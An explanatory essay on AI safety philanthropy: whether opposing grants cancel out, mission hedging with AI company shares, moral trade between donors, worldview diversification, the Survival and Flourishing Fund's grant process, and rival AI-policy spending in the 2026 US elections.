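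OpenAI still listed Karnofsky as a director a little over two years after its founding. It created a for-profit arm in 2019 and raised $1 billion from Microsoft. Karnofsky later left the board, citing a potential conflict of interest because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had helped launch Anthropic. In November 2023 the board fired OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Helen Toner, a director who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, said the decision was about "the board's ability to effectively supervise the company". Altman returned within days. Toner and her fellow director Tasha McCauley left the board, according to Gizmodo's *The Old OpenAI Board*.

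The episode is fairly good evidence about the option. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* cites Adner and Levinthal for the view that a real option needs a credible right, a limited downside and a meaningful later decision. Directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but that right was much weaker than it looked because employees and investors had enough power to reverse the decision. The downside was limited only for Open Philanthropy, which could lose no more than $30 million. It could not undo whatever the grant had done for OpenAI's growth, because by then OpenAI no longer needed the money.

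It is much harder to tell whether the grant did good or harm overall. OpenAI became one of the most powerful AI companies, but the grant's effect is only what would have gone differently without it. In the forum discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a contributor who had talked to Karnofsky about the history is virtually certain that OpenAI would have started without Open Philanthropy. The contributor thinks it would probably have run short of money sooner, then raised more funds and created its for-profit arm earlier. The other early donors might also have given more.

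Another contributor replies that money buys chances at a breakthrough. In this picture, OpenAI draws balls from an urn at $1 million each, and one in a hundred is a winner. Thirty extra draws add 26 percentage points to the chance of winning if OpenAI has no other money, about 10 points if it can already afford 100 draws, and only about 1 if it can afford 300. The strength of the argument depends on how much money OpenAI could have found elsewhere. Its original funders had pledged up to $1 billion, which suggests a small effect, though a pledge is not the same as cash. A critic who had sat on the board of a similar laboratory thinks the urn is a bad analogy in any case. In his experience, investors paid for a good story and small milestones, not for one spectacular result.

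The benefits of the seat are just as uncertain. The first contributor says that Karnofsky encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but admits it is hard to establish what any one director changed. Karnofsky has said that faster AI progress is bad, all else equal, because it leaves less time to prepare, but that OpenAI also set some good precedents. So the grant may have slightly sped up AI progress and slightly improved OpenAI's conduct, but nobody has measured either effect. The board's defeat in 2023 doesn't settle whether the grant helped or harmed overall, and a successful intervention by the board wouldn't have settled it either.

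### Saving money and building capacity

If today's options are all doubtful, the trustees could try to put later decision-makers in a better position. Greaves and MacAskill defend this in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), which argues that the far future should be the main concern in many present decisions. Even if nothing people can do now is expected to improve the far future more than the best near-term charity improves the present, they argue, further research may be very likely to find something that would. That research could then be the best use of money now, provided that later governments and donors took notice of the results.

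The trustees' other option is to save the money. Greaves and MacAskill imagine a national fund that invests its money and pays out only when a sufficiently good opportunity appears. They accept that a future government might misuse it, but think constitutional protection would lower this risk and investment returns would compensate for the rest. If the trustees invested $10 million at 5 percent a year, it would grow to about $16.3 million in ten years. If there were also a 2 percent chance each year that their successors lost or wasted all of it, the expected sum would be about $13.3 million. That is better than spending the money on two campaigns that cancel each other out, though AI might advance so fast that $13.3 million in ten years would buy less safety than $10 million buys now.

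DiGiovanni, who thinks that people know too little about the possible consequences to say which actions do more good overall, replies that it is unclear whether capacity-building helps or harms, too. He treats visible forms of it, such as building a movement or gaining influence over AI companies, separately from quiet ones. A movement that warns of powerful AI may attract people who want to build it, and helping the United States win the AI race might strengthen liberal democracy while making misaligned AI more likely. Power for people who share the funder's values is also hard to preserve over the long run, and attempts to increase it may reduce it instead.

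Even quiet ways of keeping options open, such as saving money and doing research without publicising it, could do harm. DiGiovanni agrees that they could help a funder's successors find better projects, but he warns that other donors might copy a foundation that saves, and so fail to fund something urgent that would have done a lot of good. After doing research, the foundation might also choose a project that turns out worse than what it would have done otherwise. He expects people to find these worries petty, and thinks this is because they give too much weight to the consequences they intend.

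DiGiovanni's reply is strongest against Greaves and MacAskill's assumption that better-informed successors will do better by the standards of the people who saved the money. It is less clear that an imagined chain of imitators should count for as much as the fact that the trustees still have $10 million. He would answer that nobody can show it counts for less. If he is right, the same applies to the two seeds, and option value cannot be a reason to fund them, because option value also depends on the assumption that learning more leads to better choices.

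The trustees can rank some of these plans without knowing how accurate their information will be. If *q* could be anything from 0.45 to 0.85, seeding both campaigns and following the signal is worth between −$15 million and $9 million, so maximality permits either that plan or keeping the money. But a $1 million study that is as accurate as the seeds is worth $1 million more than seeding at every value of *q*. The trustees should therefore pay for the study instead of seeding both campaigns, unless they would learn something extra from the campaigns or could not build them later.

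## Does investing in AI companies to fund AI safety cancel itself out?

If the trustees save their $10 million, they have to decide what to hold in the meantime. Some large donors to AI safety hold shares in AI companies. These investments may speed up the technology that the donors' grants are meant to make safer, which looks like another way of funding both sides. But unlike a campaign, a successful company pays its backers, and it may pay them most when AI is advancing fastest.

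### Jaan Tallinn's policy

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who made his fortune from Skype, has invested more than $100 million in over 100 start-ups. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*, which draws on a 2023 interview, reports that he was an early backer of DeepMind, an AI company, and led a $124 million funding round for Anthropic. He invested because he considered AI a threat and wanted to "displace money that doesn't care".

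He was glad that Anthropic, a company focused on safety, would exist, but he also called it "proliferation", since one more competitor could speed up the whole field. By 2023 he thought his plan had failed. The Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, had organised a letter asking AI companies to pause new research for six months, and Anthropic and other labs he had funded had not signed it.

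Tallinn later defended his investments on different grounds. In an online discussion about Anthropic, he described his policy as roughly "invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety" and gave three reasons for it. First, prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, so venture capitalists would probably have funded Anthropic from the start if he had stayed out. Second, he donates more when he is richer. Third, the world needs his donations more if AI progresses faster.

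The claim about founders is meant to show that his investments do little harm, but it also weakens his 2023 argument. If Anthropic would have raised the same money anyway, his investment mostly changed who owned the shares, and could make the company safer only if the owners influenced what it did. The other two reasons concern the benefit of investing and would apply even if he had no influence.

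### Mission hedging

The economist Brigitte Roth Tran calls this kind of investment mission hedging. *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (Roth Tran 2017) examines how much a foundation should invest in a company whose business works against the foundation's mission. Some foundations sell such shares on principle, and others ignore their mission when they invest. Roth Tran argues that a foundation may do better by buying more of these shares. If smoking increases, for example, a foundation that fights lung cancer needs more money, and tobacco shares may provide it.

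In her model, a foundation chooses its investments, and then a shock changes both their returns and the amount of harm in the world. The foundation spends whatever it has by then on reducing the harm. Let *R* be the amount that a dollar invested today grows to, and *M* the good that a charitable dollar does when the foundation spends it. For small sums, the expected good per dollar invested is

E[*RM*] = E[*R*] × E[*M*] + Cov(*R*, *M*).

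The first term is the average return times the average value of a charitable dollar. The second is the covariance between the return and that value, which is positive if the investment tends to pay more when charitable money is more useful.

In the following example, fast and slow AI progress are equally likely. All the numbers are invented.

| | Fast progress | Slow progress | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
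| Good done by a charitable dollar | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| $1 in an index fund grows to | $1.10 | $1.10 | $1.10 |
| $1 in an AI company grows to | $1.80 | $0.40 | $1.10 |
| Good done through the index fund | 3.3 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Good done through the AI company | 5.4 | 0.4 | 2.9 |

Both investments have the same average return, but the AI stake does 0.7 units more good per dollar invested because it pays more when money does more good. The investment may also do harm, for instance by speeding up AI. In this example, the policy is worthwhile only if that harm is below 0.7 units per dollar invested. The netting argument doesn't settle the question, because here the returns from the investment can fund safety work.

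Hauke Hillebrandt, who extended mission hedging to AI and other causes, gives a climate example in which the donor accepts a lower average return. A $1 million endowment earns $50,000 a year in ordinary shares. In fossil fuel shares it earns $10,000 if warming is mild and $60,000 if it is severe, or $35,000 on average if the two are equally likely. Suppose $1,000 buys 10 years of healthy life in the mild case and 100 in the severe one. The ordinary shares then pay for 2,750 years on average and the fossil fuel shares pay for 3,050, which is about 11 percent more with 30 percent less money. These figures are also illustrative, and they leave out any harm from the investment.

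The hedge works only if a charitable dollar does more good when the problem is worse. Roth Tran describes two ways this can happen. The damage may accelerate, as when developers destroy the last part of a species' habitat. Or a programme may solve a fixed proportion of the problem, as when an advertising campaign persuades a given share of smokers to quit. Whether a dollar also does more good when the problem is worse in AI safety is less clear. Faster AI progress could make each safety grant more valuable because researchers will have done less work by the time it is needed, or less valuable because nobody will have time to use the results.

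If a charitable dollar does *x* units of good in the fast world and still does 1 unit in the slow world, the AI stake's advantage over the index fund is 0.35(*x* − 1). This is 0.7 at *x* = 3 and zero at *x* = 1. Below *x* = 1, the AI stake is the worse investment even if it does no harm. A donor who expects very fast progress to leave no time for safety work should therefore avoid AI shares or spend the money now.

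Mission hedging also suits only donors committed to one cause. Hillebrandt notes that someone who might later switch causes may do better by earning as much as possible. Roth Tran told the American Economic Association (2019) that mission hedging is "a specific strategy for specific foundations" and that she was not arguing against divestment in general.

### How much harm the investment does

When a foundation buys shares on a stock exchange, the money goes to another investor, not to the company. Large purchases can help the company by raising its share price, which lets it raise money more cheaply later. But Roth Tran finds little evidence that ordinary purchases matter much. In one model she cites, the departure of environmentally minded investors makes a polluting company adopt cleaner technology only if they account for at least a fifth of all investment in it. The trustees' $10 million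 would have almost no effect on a large listed company.

A start-up's early investors, by contrast, pay for its staff and computers. Hillebrandt warns that funding a start-up can cause harm that would not otherwise have happened, since the founders might not have found the money elsewhere. This objection applies to Tallinn's stake in Anthropic much more than to shares in a chip maker.

The harm from an early investment depends on how much it adds to what the company would have raised anyway. Suppose each extra dollar that reaches an AI company does 5 units of harm by speeding up the field. If the founders could have raised 90 cents of each dollar from a safety-minded investor elsewhere, that dollar adds 10 cents and does 0.5 units of harm, which is below the example's limit of 0.7. If they could have raised only 80 cents elsewhere, it does 1 unit of harm, and the donor should have bought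 the index fund. The policy breaks even when each invested dollar adds 14 cents.

Tallinn and his critics disagree about this number. One critic argued that Anthropic would have had a harder start without him and Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder who invested in the same round, especially if the wider AI safety community had also refused to support it. Tallinn replied that the founders would certainly have raised as much, perhaps on better terms, but that they did not want investors who cared mainly about profit to have much influence on their early strategy. He conceded that being able to point to like-minded investors may have helped them recruit. An investor whose money is easy to replace could therefore still speed up a company by making good engineers more willing to join it.

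Another problem is that many investors may reason this way. If ten worried investors each expect the other nine to fund a company, each can conclude that their own money makes no difference, but if all ten stayed out, the company might start a year later. Tallinn accepts this as a fair criticism from the standpoint of functional decision theory, which he uses loosely to mean choosing a policy for everyone who reasons as he does. Whether it changes the answer depends on how many such investors there are and whether ordinary venture capitalists would have replaced all of them.

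Tallinn agreed that it was an open question whether the safety work he funds has made up for the added competition, and added that "sign uncertainty sucks".

### Why Wei Dai declined

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI risk for many years, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic. He did not want to signal approval of its plans and safety views, or take part personally in work he thought increased existential risk. He also worried that owning shares would bias what he thought and said about the company. He did not rely on the argument about investors who reason alike, because his best guess is that people's decisions are too loosely connected for it to matter much.

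Tallinn said the risk of signalling approval had made him hesitate as well, but he can't see that the world would obviously be better if he had declined. A critic suggested that investors publish their concerns about a company before investing, so that engineers thinking of joining would know what to watch for. Roth Tran suggests that a foundation explain that its investment is strategic. Either step would reduce the false impression of approval, though a company might prefer an investor who kept quiet.

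The conflict of interest is harder to remove. Suppose the trustees held most of their endowment in Anthropic shares and a campaign for a pause applied for a grant. If the campaign succeeded, the shares would probably fall. A mission hedger would accept this, because the foundation would need less money in a world with slower AI. But the trustees would judge the application knowing that approving it could cost them most of their endowment. They could give the decision to people who do not manage the investments, but those people's future budgets would still depend on the share price.

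Somebody later asked Dai whether he regretted missing a return of about 350 times his money. He said no, partly because he finds it hard to identify people he could fund without doing more harm than good. For example, when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was trying to build a safe AI itself, he thought it should campaign for a pause. Now that it does campaign for one, he worries that it is too confident that AI systems will turn out to be misaligned, which could cause a backlash if alignment proves fairly easy. He has often regretted his past attempts to direct money to others.

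Dai's doubt is about *M*, the good that a charitable dollar does. If *M* is zero on average in both the fast and the slow world, 350 times as many dollars also do no good on average. The trustees therefore shouldn't buy AI shares to pay for a campaign when they can't tell whether it helps or harms. They first need a project that they expect to help, such as the security fellowships, and that will still be worth funding when AI is advancing quickly.

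### Michael Dickens's model

In 2022 Michael Dickens built a model to test whether donors worried about AI should hedge in this way. It compares two places an investor could put the next dollar from the sale of an existing holding. One is a hedge, such as a basket of AI shares, and the other is a diversified portfolio that offers the best return for its risk. Dickens assumed that the hedge would return 7 percent a year, like the stock market as a whole, with a volatility (the standard deviation of yearly returns) of 25 percent. The diversified portfolio, if it held the whole world's shares and bonds, would return 5 percent with a volatility of 9 percent.

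The steadier world portfolio usually does better because an investor can borrow to buy more of it. Dickens assumed donors would accept 30 percent volatility. An investor could reach that level by putting about 3.3 times their own money in the world portfolio, or 1.2 times in the hedge. If borrowing costs 2 percent, the average return would be about 12 percent for the world portfolio and 8 percent for the hedge. The AI shares would have to make up the difference by paying more when money is more useful.

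How well AI shares work as a hedge depends on how much AI progress varies from year to year and how closely the shares follow it. Dickens estimated this variation at about 4 to 20 percent, using company revenues, benchmark scores and forecasts. The table shows how strongly the hedge must correlate with AI progress before it beats the world portfolio.

| Volatility of AI progress | Correlation needed |
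|---|---|
| 20 percent | about 0.25 |
| 15 percent | 0.3 |
| 10 percent | 0.5 |
| Below 10 percent | No plausible correlation is enough |

Dickens thought a simple basket of shares would have a correlation of about 0.2, and that even a carefully chosen one would probably not exceed 0.5. Across 66 industries from 1973 to 2013, the average correlation between an industry's revenue and its share returns was 0.21. Semiconductor shares had a correlation of 0.17 with progress on AI benchmarks, barely higher than the American stock market's 0.15. When Dickens replaced the world portfolio with one that favours cheap shares and recent winners, which he expects to earn more, hedging came out worse even under optimistic assumptions.

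Hedging looks much better in the invented example partly because the example assumes a perfect correlation. With the same spread of returns and a correlation of 0.2, the gain from hedging falls from 0.7 units to 0.14. An index fund that grew to $1.17 instead of $1.10 would do as much good, and it would take only a fifth as much harm from the investment to cancel the gain.

Dickens put the chance that hedging on the margin is a mistake at 70 percent. He acknowledged that he had little basis for his formula relating AI progress to the value of money. In the main version of the model, this formula makes a charitable dollar steadily more useful as progress speeds up. In another version, where wealth grows until transformative AI arrives, hedging was the worse choice under every reasonable set of inputs. He also left out any harm from investing, and including it would make hedging look even worse.

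Two of his other assumptions favour the diversified portfolio. He assumed that AI shares would do no better than the market. If they beat it by only 1 percentage point a year, they can be a better choice than the world portfolio even with a correlation of 0.2, though the reason to buy them is then mostly ordinary profit. He also assumed that donors can borrow, and thought that those who can't, such as a small foundation whose board would never agree to borrow more than twice its endowment, should probably hedge.

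His data also end in 2021, when AI was a small part of the business of companies like Google. Investors can now buy shares in companies that do little besides AI, and those shares may follow AI progress more closely than the old industry averages suggest. But nobody has enough years of data to measure how closely.

### AI fortunes and safety funding in 2026

Anthropic's founders hold a very large stake of this kind. In January, Fortune (2026) reported that all seven had pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, then estimated at about $3.7 billion each, or about $21 billion in total for the pledge. In November the company went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* put the same pledge at $112 billion. Amodei believes AI progress sped up drastically during that year. If he is right, the founders' charitable wealth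 grew when a mission hedger would want it to.

This is weak evidence for the strategy because it comes from one successful company. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by the donor Sam Bankman-Fried, also bought $500 million of Anthropic shares, but it collapsed before it could give the proceeds away. The Next Web's *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy* reports that effective altruism is still recovering. Share prices can also fall while AI keeps improving. *Most donors get risk wrong* notes that semiconductor and AI hardware shares lost more than $1 trillion in a single month, and recommends that large donors take less risk with their wealth and more with their grants.

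Investors also have to turn paper wealth into cash before it can fund anything. Tallinn calls illiquidity a big constraint on his giving and accepts that his policy doesn't work well if powerful AI arrives very soon. In the invented example, suppose an investor in the fast world can sell only a fraction *s* of the AI stake before the money stops being useful. The stake then does 2.7*s* + 0.2 units of good on average, and the index fund is better if *s* is below about 74 percent. According to KSL, many Anthropic employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until next spring.

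It is unclear how much of the money will reach AI safety. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) points out that the founders can withdraw their pledge and that its value depends on the share price. KSL quotes Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, who thinks few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". Global health and animal welfare charities also hope for some of the money. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* notes that Dario and Daniela Amodei have distanced themselves from effective altruism, whose donors have paid for much of the existing safety work.

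If even a few percent goes to AI safety, other donors have less reason to hedge. Safety groups would then have plenty of money in the worlds where AI companies do well, so an extra dollar would do less good there. If this lowered *x*, the value of a charitable dollar in the fast world, from 3 to 1.5, the AI stake's advantage in the example would fall from 0.7 to about 0.18. A new foundation might then do better to hold assets that keep their value when AI shares crash and other safety donors have to cut their grants.

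People who think Anthropic is the most careful AI company have a further reason not to hold its shares as a hedge. On their view, safety grants matter more if a reckless rival takes the lead, which is when Anthropic's shares would pay least. Shares in the rivals would be a better hedge, although many safety donors would find them harder to own.

The growth of AI fortunes has also started an argument about when to spend them. The philosopher William MacAskill favours saving most of the money until AI progress becomes extremely fast, while spending perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year on good opportunities now. Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* replies that donors can't easily jump from small grants to huge ones, because it takes time to see which grants worked. It also cites the $20 billion that campaigns will spend on the 2026 American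 elections as a sign that donors could already put much more money to use.

The expected increase in donations is a reason for a small donor to give early. If other people will give a charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year, an extra $100,000 raises its budget by 10 percent now but by only 1 percent later. An AI investment would have to grow roughly tenfold in that year for the later gift to raise the budget by the same percentage. The trustees' $10 million may therefore do more for security fellowships if they give it before Anthropic's employees can sell their shares than if they wait, even after a good year on the stock market.

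## What should happen when opposing bets belong to different donors or worldviews?

The trustees can keep their own grants from offsetting each other by funding only one campaign or neither, but they can't control what other donors fund. In AI policy, opposing campaigns usually have different backers, each confident of being right. A large foundation can have the same problem internally if its departments have different aims. In either case, the grants may offset each other even though nobody decided to fund both sides.

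### Moral trade

In *Moral Trade*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2015) imagines two colleagues who disagree about guns. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a charity fighting a gun control bill, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to one supporting it. An onlooker points out that the gifts will cancel out, and that both donors also think well of Oxfam, an anti-poverty charity. Each would rather help their own side than Oxfam, but both prefer $2,000 for Oxfam to two gifts that achieve nothing, so they agree to give to Oxfam instead. Ord calls this a moral trade, a trade made possible by the parties' different moral views.

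Donors who disagree about the pace of AI could make the same deal. Suppose one is 90 percent sure that faster AI helps, the other is 90 percent sure that it harms, and each has $10 million. As before, $1 million for either campaign changes the pace enough to do one unit of good or harm, and $1 million for the security fellowships does 0.1 units of good. Each donor expects $1 million for their own campaign to do 0.8 units of good (0.9 − 0.1), eight times as much as the same amount for the fellowships. But if both fund their campaigns, the pace stays the same and neither donor gains anything, whereas if both fund the fellowships, they do 2 units of good by either donor's estimate.

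The campaigns don't have to be equally effective for a trade to work. Let *k* be how much a dollar for the other side achieves compared with a dollar for one's own side, and let *s* be the value of a dollar for the shared charity, again compared with a dollar for one's own side. If each donor has a dollar, fighting leaves 1 − *k* and trading gives 2*s*, so a donor should trade if

*s* > (1 − *k*) / 2.

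In one of Ord's examples, each donor believes their own campaigners are twice as effective as the other side's. They should still trade if Oxfam is more than a quarter as good as their own campaign. For the two AI donors, *s* is only 0.125, so a trade is worthwhile only if both think the other side's campaign is more than three-quarters as effective as their own. Committed people may find that hard to accept, because those who think their arguments are better also tend to expect those arguments to persuade more legislators.

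Trust is a bigger obstacle. If one AI donor secretly funds a campaign while the other pays for fellowships, the cheat gains 9 units by their own values and the honest donor loses 7. Ord uses the term "factual trust" for confidence that the other party will keep a promise. Receipts, deals that either side may end each year, and deposits that a cheat would forfeit can all help. Ord finds "counterfactual trust" harder to secure, because it concerns what the other party would have done without the deal. A donor who had already lost interest in a campaign could offer to give up a grant they were never going to make, and no contract could prevent this.

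Moral trade has worked on a fairly large scale with votes. In the 2000 and 2004 US presidential elections, thousands of people used websites to swap votes with someone in another state, so that a vote for a major candidate would count where the race was close. A federal appeals court later found vote swapping legal. In 2012 a site called Repledge tried to arrange a similar trade with political donations. It planned to match gifts to the two main parties, send the matched money to charities, and pass on only the surplus. Its founder asked the Federal Election Commission for advice, the commissioners split 3–3, and the site closed before anyone had traded. Ord knows of no legal obstacle to a similar site for gifts that are not election contributions, so charities that lobby on AI could be a better place to start.

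### Compromises, trades and offsets

Donors can still reach an agreement if their projects don't conflict, but the shared project then has to be much better. When *k* is zero in the formula, it must be at least half as good as each donor's favourite. For example, a supporter of alignment research and a supporter of preparations for a long halt might compromise by both funding equipment that shows what AI chips are being used for. People who care about very different things, such as farm animals and AI safety, will rarely find a project that good by both their standards.

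Unequal budgets also make compromise harder. If one donor has $9 million and the other has $1 million, pooling the money multiplies the smaller budget by ten. The poorer donor should agree if the shared project is at least a tenth as good per dollar as their favourite, but the richer donor should agree only if it is at least nine-tenths as good.

In a trade, each party gives up a project that the other considers harmful. When *k* is close to one, almost any alternative is good enough, because the original projects would together have achieved almost nothing. The parties don't need to agree on where the money should go. A backer of open weights and a backer of restrictions could each drop their campaign and fund something else that the other merely tolerates.

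In an offset, the parties keep their favourite projects and pay to reduce the side effects. A funder of central oversight might pay for independent auditors to satisfy a donor who fears coups. In return, that donor might pay for the auditors to work fast enough to avoid delaying urgent safety decisions. Offsets are harder to arrange when only one side's project harms the other's goals. Data centres may worsen climate change, but a climate charity has little effect on AI safety, so an AI funder gains nothing from the exchange. The climate donor would have to offer something else, such as a grant to a charity that the AI funder likes.

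Some deals depend on one party paying the other back later. A donor who thinks this decade will decide how AI turns out might borrow from a global health donor and promise to repay the money in ten years. By then the borrower may have run out of money or found a new emergency that seems more important than the debt. Such a loan is safer between two budgets within one foundation, because the board controls both.

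### Several worldviews inside one foundation

Some foundations deliberately divide their money this way. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky described worldview diversification, in which a funder puts substantial resources behind each worldview it finds highly plausible. A worldview is a set of moral and factual beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving. Coefficient Giving's current statement of the approach, *Worldview Diversification*, lists four worldviews. Their respective priorities are measurable gains in health and income, the prevention of global catastrophes, scientific and technological progress, and the welfare of animals as well as people.

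Separate budgets can work against each other. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, by Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, describes a donor named Jane who is equally torn between a moral theory on which creating happy people is good and one on which creating anyone is wrong. If she divides her savings between a fertility programme and a contraception programme, the same number of children will be born as if she had given nothing. She could instead fund bed nets against malaria, which would do some good according to both theories.

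The three philosophers recommend that Jane imagine a representative for each theory, give each one a share of her money in proportion to how likely she thinks the theory is, and let them bargain. Let *f*, *c* and *m* be the shares of her savings that go to fertility, contraception and malaria nets. In their example the first theory values the result at 10*f* − 10*c* + 3*m* and the second at −10*f* + 10*c* + 3*m*. An even split between the first two programmes, which is what happens if the representatives can't agree, is worth zero to both. The Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule from game theory, maximises the product of the two sides' gains over that outcome:

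(10*f* − 10*c* + 3*m*)(−10*f* + 10*c* + 3*m*) = 9*m*² − 100(*f* − *c*)².

The product is largest when all the money goes to the nets. Multiplying either theory's values by ten wouldn't change this, so Jane doesn't need a common scale for the two theories.

A foundation could be torn between moral views about AI in the same way. Bostrom's reasons for speed count only people now alive, while many reasons for delay depend on future generations. A board that found both views plausible might give each a budget and so fund two opposed campaigns. If Jane's formulas applied to speed and slowing, with the security fellowships in place of the nets, a board that gave the views equal weight should put everything into the fellowships. If it gave speed 60 percent of the weight, under the bargain it would put about 12 percent of the money into the campaign for speed and 88 percent into the fellowships.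 It would never fund both campaigns, since moving equal sums from each to the fellowships would be better according to both views.

Fixed budgets can waste money even when no two grants conflict. In *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, the researcher Nuño Sempere objects that fixed budgets imply inconsistent relative values. Suppose an extra $1 million for AI safety would do 5 units of good this year and 2 next year, while the same sum for animal welfare would do 2 this year and 5 next year, each on its own scale. If a foundation leaves both budgets alone, it acts this year as though 2 units for animals were worth at least 5 for AI safety, and next year as though 2 units for AI safety were worth at least 5 for animals. If it instead moved $1 million from animals to AI safety this year and moved it back next year, both causes would gain 3 units.

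Coefficient Giving defends separate budgets mainly on the grounds that some values have no common scale. If someone gives equal weight to human and animal suffering, others may think they are missing what is especially bad about human suffering, and more data will not settle the dispute. Coefficient Giving admits that this view is controversial, and that dividing money according to how plausible each worldview is will not maximise impact by any single standard. It also gives practical reasons for separate budgets, such as diminishing returns and the ability to change course quickly.

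The defence explains why a foundation might not give everything to one cause, but it doesn't answer Sempere's objection. Moving the $1 million back and forth leaves each cause better off on its own scale, so nobody has to compare people with animals. Jane's case is similar, because the even split is wrong under both of her theories. The lack of a common scale therefore can't justify funding direct opposites when a third project looks good on every scale.

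Saving can recover part of the loss. Sempere quotes a 2017 post by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) saying that each pool of money would have its own standards for giving now or saving for later. The animal welfare officer in the example could save $1 million this year and gain the 3 units on their own. But the AI safety officer wants to spend next year's money now, and needs to borrow it from somebody. Sempere regards trading between worldviews as a hack, because the terms would depend on who negotiates best. He would rather funders estimated the relative value of different causes. He concedes that such estimates are very rudimentary for speculative work on the long-term future, which includes much of AI safety, and that he knows little about how Open Philanthropy worked internally.

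### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund combines opinions

Jaan Tallinn, whose investments in AI companies help pay for his giving, lets people who disagree recommend his grants. He does much of this through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which collects applications and recruits a regularly changing group of evaluators, called recommenders. For each application, a recommender enters a marginal value function, which shows how much good the next dollar would do after the applicant has received a given amount. The function can be as simple as a value for the first dollar and the sum at which further money becomes useless. Tallinn enters similar functions for how much he wants to defer to each recommender. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), an algorithm then cycles through the recommenders, allocating money based on each one's functions.

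The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement* explains that the process is meant to favour projects that excite at least one recommender, rather than projects that excite all of them. This suits unusual research, which a committee might reject, but it could also lead the fund to pay for directly opposed projects. Suppose one recommender values the first dollar at 1 for a campaign to speed up AI and at 0 for a campaign to slow it down, a second does the reverse, and both value the fellowships at 0.6. If they take turns allocating money, the two campaigns are funded first. If the algorithm instead averaged their valuations, it would score each campaign at 0.5 and fund the fellowships first.

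In 2025 the fund added an average of this kind. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", a simulated participant that uses the average of everyone's functions. Twelve human recommenders also took part, six in the main track and three each in the fairness and freedom tracks. Together with the simulated participant, they recommended $34.33 million, above the $10 million to $20 million the fund had expected. The main track accounted for $14.97 million, the freedom track $13.99 million, the fairness track $1.8 million and the simulated participant $3.58 million.

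The tracks often favoured different groups. The freedom track supplied $1,561,000 of the $1,607,000 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The fairness track and the simulated average gave it nothing. The simulated average supplied $676,000 of the $919,000 for FAR AI, a safety research group, while the main track gave it only $63,000. These figures fit the idea that turn-taking favours groups with enthusiastic backers, while averaging favours those with broad support. But a recommender may also give a group little because others have already met its needs.

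In its larger 2026 main round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund expects to distribute $63.64 million, compared with an estimate of $14 million to $28 million. Dustin Moskovitz has joined Tallinn as a funder. The recommendations include about $1.5 million for PauseAI Global, which campaigns for a pause, $1.3 million for the AI Futures Project, and $1.04 million for the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank.

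Tallinn has said that sign uncertainty comes up repeatedly in these rounds' debates, but nothing published shows that the grants cancel each other out. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's list gives amounts and usually describes the purpose only as "general support". To find a conflict, someone would have to compare what two groups did about the same bill or company. Even that comparison would be incomplete, because Tallinn has said that about half of his giving is not on the list. The method offers limited protection against conflicts, since each function describes a single application and doesn't show how one grant would change the value of another. Recommenders can adjust their functions after talking to each other, so avoiding conflicts depends on somebody raising them.

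### Rival spending in the 2026 elections

Donors on opposite sides of AI regulation spent heavily on the November 2026 American elections, mostly through super PACs, which may spend unlimited amounts if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, whose backers include OpenAI president Greg Brockman and investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, wants light national rules, while Public First wants stricter ones. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026), which draws on federal filings, says that Leading the Future had $125 million from donors and that Public First's political arm had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

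They did not spend all of it on the campaign. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and Public First says it spent more than $63 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Ten of the 17 congressional candidates Public First backed won, as did 41 of Leading the Future's 48, but many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats. Guardrails Alliance, another group that wants tighter rules, spent more than $1 million against two candidates, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

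A simple contest model, which economists associate with Gordon Tullock, shows how such spending can be wasted. If one side spends *x* and the other spends *y*, the first side's chance of winning is

*x* / (*x* + *y*).

If a side's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, a side that spends $100 million against $20 million has a chance of 100/120, or about 83 percent. Cutting both budgets by nine-tenths, to $10 million and $2 million, would free $108 million without changing that chance. With the 2026 figures of $63 million against $54 million, Public First's side has a 54 percent chance, and would still have it after the same cut.

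The model fits the elections only loosely. The clearest direct contest was a Democratic primary in New York, where Public First spent $15 million to help Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI law, and Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. Under the model, Bores's side had a 65 percent chance of winning, but he lost. One race can't refute a probability, but money was plainly not the only influence. In most races the two networks did not oppose each other. They also spent little on close contests in November. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports an analysis by The Intercept, which found that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October.

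### Why disarming is hard

Each side can raise its chance of winning by spending more, whatever the other does. If winning is worth as much to each side as $200 million spent on other causes, then in the model each spends a quarter of that, $50 million, and the odds are even. They could agree to spend $5 million each, which would keep the odds even and save $90 million in total. But a side that secretly spent $26.6 million against the other's $5 million would raise its chance from 50 to 84 percent. Deep cuts make cheating more tempting because each extra dollar then changes the odds more. An extra $1 million raises the weaker side's chance by 0.7 percentage points when the sides are spending $100 million and $20 million, but by 6.4 points when they are spending $10 million and $2 million.

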